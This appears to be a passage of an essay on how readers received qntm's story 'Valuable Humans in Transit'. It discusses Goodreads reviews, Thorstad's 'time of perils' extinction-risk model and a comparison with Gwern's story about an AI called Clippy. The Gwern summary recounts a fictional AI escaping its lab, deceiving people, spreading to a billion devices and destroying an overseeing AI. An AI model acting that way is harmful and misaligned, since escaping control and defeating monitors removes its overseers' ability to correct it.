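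"Lena" gets much more attention than the title story, including the Hacker News and MetaFilter discussions described earlier. About 2,900 people have rated the collection on Goodreads, and 83 per cent gave it four or five stars. Of the 26 written reviews at the top of the page, ten mention "Lena" and six mention the title story. All six also mention "Lena", and four of them go through the book more or less story by story. Only two reviewers, Gavin and Stephan, singled out the title story.

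### The first months

In a line for the hardcover, quoted on Goodreads, the novelist Charles Stross found in the book "a refreshing dose of existential despair at the transhuman condition", a description that suits "Lena" better than a story about a rescue. In January 2023 a Goodreads reviewer called "Lena" one of the most horrific stories they had ever read and added that the rest "ain't bad either". In his *Book Review* (March 2023), Terence Eden recommends trying "Lena" first, since anyone who likes it will enjoy the collection. He thought some of the other stories were far too short and didn't mention the title story.

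Oleksandr Zholud rated every story on 5 April 2023, giving five stars to "Lena" and four to the title story. Four days later, Gavin posted the only review that draws a general argument from the title story.

### The guardian argument

Gavin, a Goodreads reviewer, thinks the story illustrates why existential risk is concentrated in the near future. If we make it through, he says, we will have "powerful guardians". People have to deal with every threat themselves until a friendly superintelligence, which would be much more capable, exists to do it for them. Goodreads doesn't give Gavin's surname, and he may be the AI researcher Gavin Leech, but nothing on the page confirms it.

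Suppose the risk of extinction is 1 in 6 every century, forever. The chance of surviving one century is 5/6, the chance of surviving two is 25/36, and so on. These chances add up to 5, which is the number of further centuries humanity can expect. Now suppose a guardian arrives after one such century and cuts the risk to 1 in 10,000 per century. Humanity has a 5 in 6 chance of surviving until then, and if it does, it can expect 10,000 centuries in all, counting the first. The average is about 8,300 centuries.

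Gavin means that the guardian concentrates extinction risk in the first century. With the guardian, more than 99 per cent of the risk over the next thousand years falls in that century, compared with only about a fifth without it.

The obvious objection appears in the work of the philosopher David Thorstad, though he was not writing about Hughes. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) extends a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski to ask whether a high risk of extinction makes it more valuable to reduce that risk, as many people assume. The table applies a simple version of the model to several cases. The last column shows how many expected centuries humanity would gain from eliminating this century's risk while leaving later centuries unchanged.

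| Extinction risk per century | Expected further centuries | Gain from removing this century's risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 for ever | 5 | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 for ever | 9,999 | 1 |
| 1 in 6 for one century, then 1 in 10,000 | 8,300 | 1,700 |
| 1 in 6 for one century, then 1 in 100 | 83 | 17 |
| 1 in 6 for ten centuries, then 1 in 10,000 | 1,600 | 320 |

If the risk stays constant, removing it for one century gains one century, however high or low the risk is. This is because survivors of a high risk soon die of something else, while a low risk leaves hardly any danger to remove. Thorstad finds that under a range of other assumptions, pessimism about the risk weakens the case for reducing it.

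The large gains appear only if the risk is high now and will soon become very low. Thorstad considers this hypothesis, called the *time of perils*, questionable. Present danger is no evidence of future safety, so the fall in risk needs a separate argument. The fall must also be quick and steep, as the last two rows show. A guardian that reduced the risk only to 1 in 100 would leave humanity with an expected 83 centuries.

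Gavin's guardian could supply the missing argument, but Hughes's story isn't evidence that such a guardian will arrive, because Hughes wrote the benevolent machine into his world. The guardian would also have to stay benevolent for 8,300 centuries, or 830,000 years, more than twice as long as our species has existed.

Settling space may be another way to reduce the risk. In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Rendall (2024) replies to Thorstad and suspects that without "a real game-changer" humanity is doomed in the long run. If ten settlements each ran an independent 1 in 6 risk per century, the chance of losing all ten in the same century would be about 1 in 60 million. But the risks might not be independent, since a hostile superintelligence might go after every settlement. The narrator's passengers could be worse off than the settlers, because if they are all in one archive, a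 single accident could destroy everyone.

Another objection is that building the guardian may be the most dangerous thing humanity ever does. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 6, with the risk from unaligned AI at 1 in 10 and the risk from asteroids and comets at 1 in 1,000,000. On these figures, AI is 100,000 times as dangerous as the threat in Hughes's story, so it would be absurd to build a superintelligence to defend against asteroids. A guardian might still be worth having against engineered diseases and other AIs, but only if its builders got it right.

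How much this matters depends on the alternatives. Suppose an attempt to build the guardian now has an even chance of killing everyone, and success cuts the risk to 1 in 10,000 per century. Humanity can then expect to last 5,000 centuries. If it first waits a century at the usual 1 in 6 risk, and uses the time to reduce the chance of failure to 1 in 10, it can expect 7,500, so waiting is better. But by the same arithmetic, a guardian with a 99 per cent chance of killing everyone is better than no guardian at all, by 100 centuries to 5. That is a good reason to be suspicious when somebody uses such sums to argue for haste.

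The sums also measure only survival. A guardian that kept people alive but never gave them back control of their future would score 8,300 centuries, even though it would be an existential catastrophe.

The story is a slightly odd illustration of safety under a guardian. If the narrator had only fifteen minutes' warning, humanity came very close to extinction even though a superintelligence was already watching over it.

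### The comparison with "Clippy"

Gavin also calls the story a "wishful-thinking companion" to "Clippy". He means *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, a story by the pseudonymous writer Gwern (2022) about an AI that destroys humanity. Gwern based it on real machine-learning research. Its title parodies Clippy, the talking paperclip that used to offer help in Microsoft Office. Paperclips are also the standard example of a pointless goal that a powerful AI might pursue at everyone's expense.

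Gwern's story begins with a researcher at a company called MoogleBook who starts an automated search for better learning programs and goes out to bars in San Francisco. The search is just small enough to be exempt from legal reporting rules. Overnight one of the programs, HQU, works out that it is an agent in a world and that its reward is a piece of software it might be able to control. It has also read an old web page about an evil AI called Clippy. HQU estimates the chance that it is Clippy at perhaps 0.001 per cent, but the reward Clippy could seize is so enormous that even this small chance affects its choices. Each time HQU acts as Clippy would, it thinks it more likely that it is Clippy. Before the researcher wakes up, the program has copied itself out of the company's computers.

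Clippy then steals money, buys computing power and spreads to about a billion devices, while setting people against one another online so that they don't notice. A government AI called LevAIthan notices and tells its overseers to shut everything down. LevAIthan is slow because its designers put humans in the loop for safety, and the managers who read its warning have no authority to act. Clippy destroys LevAIthan while they rerun the analysis to check it.

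All this takes about a week in Gwern's story, as an ordinary research program grows into a superintelligence. Hughes's narrator has fifteen minutes, but it is already very capable when readers meet it. It hurries because of the asteroid, whereas Clippy hurries because it doesn't know whether anyone has spotted its escape, and discovery would be fatal while there is only one copy of it. Clippy considers lying low for years but decides to move fast.

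Both stories use microscopic machines. Hughes's opens with the peaceful uses of a "universal constructor", a machine that can build anything from a design and raw materials, including a copy of itself. These uses include making food from burnt charcoal and water, which suggests that the technology existed before the emergency. Gwern rejects the idea of one tiny machine that can take any molecule apart because of thermodynamics and chemistry, and imagines an ecosystem of different machines. The Call to Reason reviewer found a similar point about grey goo in Hughes's book. Gwern's machines each run a very small neural network and coordinate among themselves, so that Clippy's main minds can think about something else. A rescuer could not turn its attention elsewhere in this way, because it has to keep track of every person.

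Clippy turns people into goo because they are simpler to manage in that form. It doesn't hate them, and it knows that its makers never intended the reward it is chasing, but it doesn't care. The narrator presumably understands human wishes no better than Clippy does. Its story is hopeful because it acts on those wishes, which is the part Gavin calls wishful. He is right that the story assumes the hard part, since greater intelligence alone would not make Clippy do the same.

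Gwern's story has had far more discussion than Hughes's. It drew 121 comments on LessWrong, including a long dispute over whether its many links to research really supported the plot. In one of the funniest, iceman, who wrote *Friendship Is Optimal* under that pen name, insists that CelestAI is much more likely to exist than Clippy, as if writing for a future AI to read. The joke is that HQU became Clippy partly by reading about Clippy, so people should publish stories about nicer machines. Another commenter congratulates iceman on saving humankind. Hughes had already published a story of that kind by 2015.

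Gavin paired the two stories, and Gwern does not seem to have done so. Gwern's *‘Sci-Fi’ directory*, a long index of fiction and writing about fiction, includes "Lena", *Ra* and other work by Hughes, but not "Valuable Humans in Transit".

### Later verdicts

Readers like the story's reversal best. Alex Chan, who gave the book five stars in the January 2024 log entry *Valuable Humans in Transit*, names the reversal among the twists that make qntm's fiction enjoyable. Chan had read several of the stories before and apparently still enjoyed them.

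Two other readers describe the collection without mentioning the title story or its rescue. In December 2024 Rhiannon Boyle wrote on Goodreads of the "dark humour of inevitable extinction" in most of the pieces, and in January 2026 Graham P. wrote that the stories "claim no comfort". The title story is the main exception to both descriptions, although a reader who distrusts its narrator could find it as bleak as the rest.

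An unnamed German-language reviewer gave the title story four stars out of five in January 2025, as did Aiden Aprt a year later. Zholud, the only other reader to rate it separately, had given it the same score. The three gave "Lena" five, four and four and a half stars. Only Stephan praised the ending, in a February 2025 review.

The story rarely makes anyone's list of favourites. A reader on Bookclubs put "Lena" third in a top three in April 2025. Two months later Drivebycuriosity chose "Gorge", "A Powerful Culture" and "The Frame-by-Frame". The Call to Reason reviewer, whose undated piece refers to "our post-ChatGPT era", disliked the stories that had nothing to do with computers, including the two about nanotechnology, finding them too far in the future and "too generic to be truly interesting". The same reviewer loved "Lena", partly because the present could easily be imagined leading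 to it. Hughes's rescue needs a great deal of technology that nobody has, so a reader who wants a future that could believably follow from the present will probably prefer "Lena".

Some readers also criticize the stories' form. Callibso, reviewing the book in September 2025, noticed how few characters and conversations qntm's stories contain and thought the stories left room for improvement. Stephen, in an undated review called *Enjoyable bleak sci-fi*, felt that some of them end as soon as the twist is resolved. DigitalRaven, in *Big ideas told well*, also undated, writes that some of the pieces are vignettes with no tension because they are too short for any real peril or conflict, and that the title story is fun to read but not a satisfying narrative.

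The story has less tension than an asteroid and a fifteen-minute limit should produce, because such a capable narrator has no equal to struggle against and the asteroid can't respond to what the narrator does. The best source of conflict would be a character who understood the rescue and didn't want to take part, but no reviewer mentions one.
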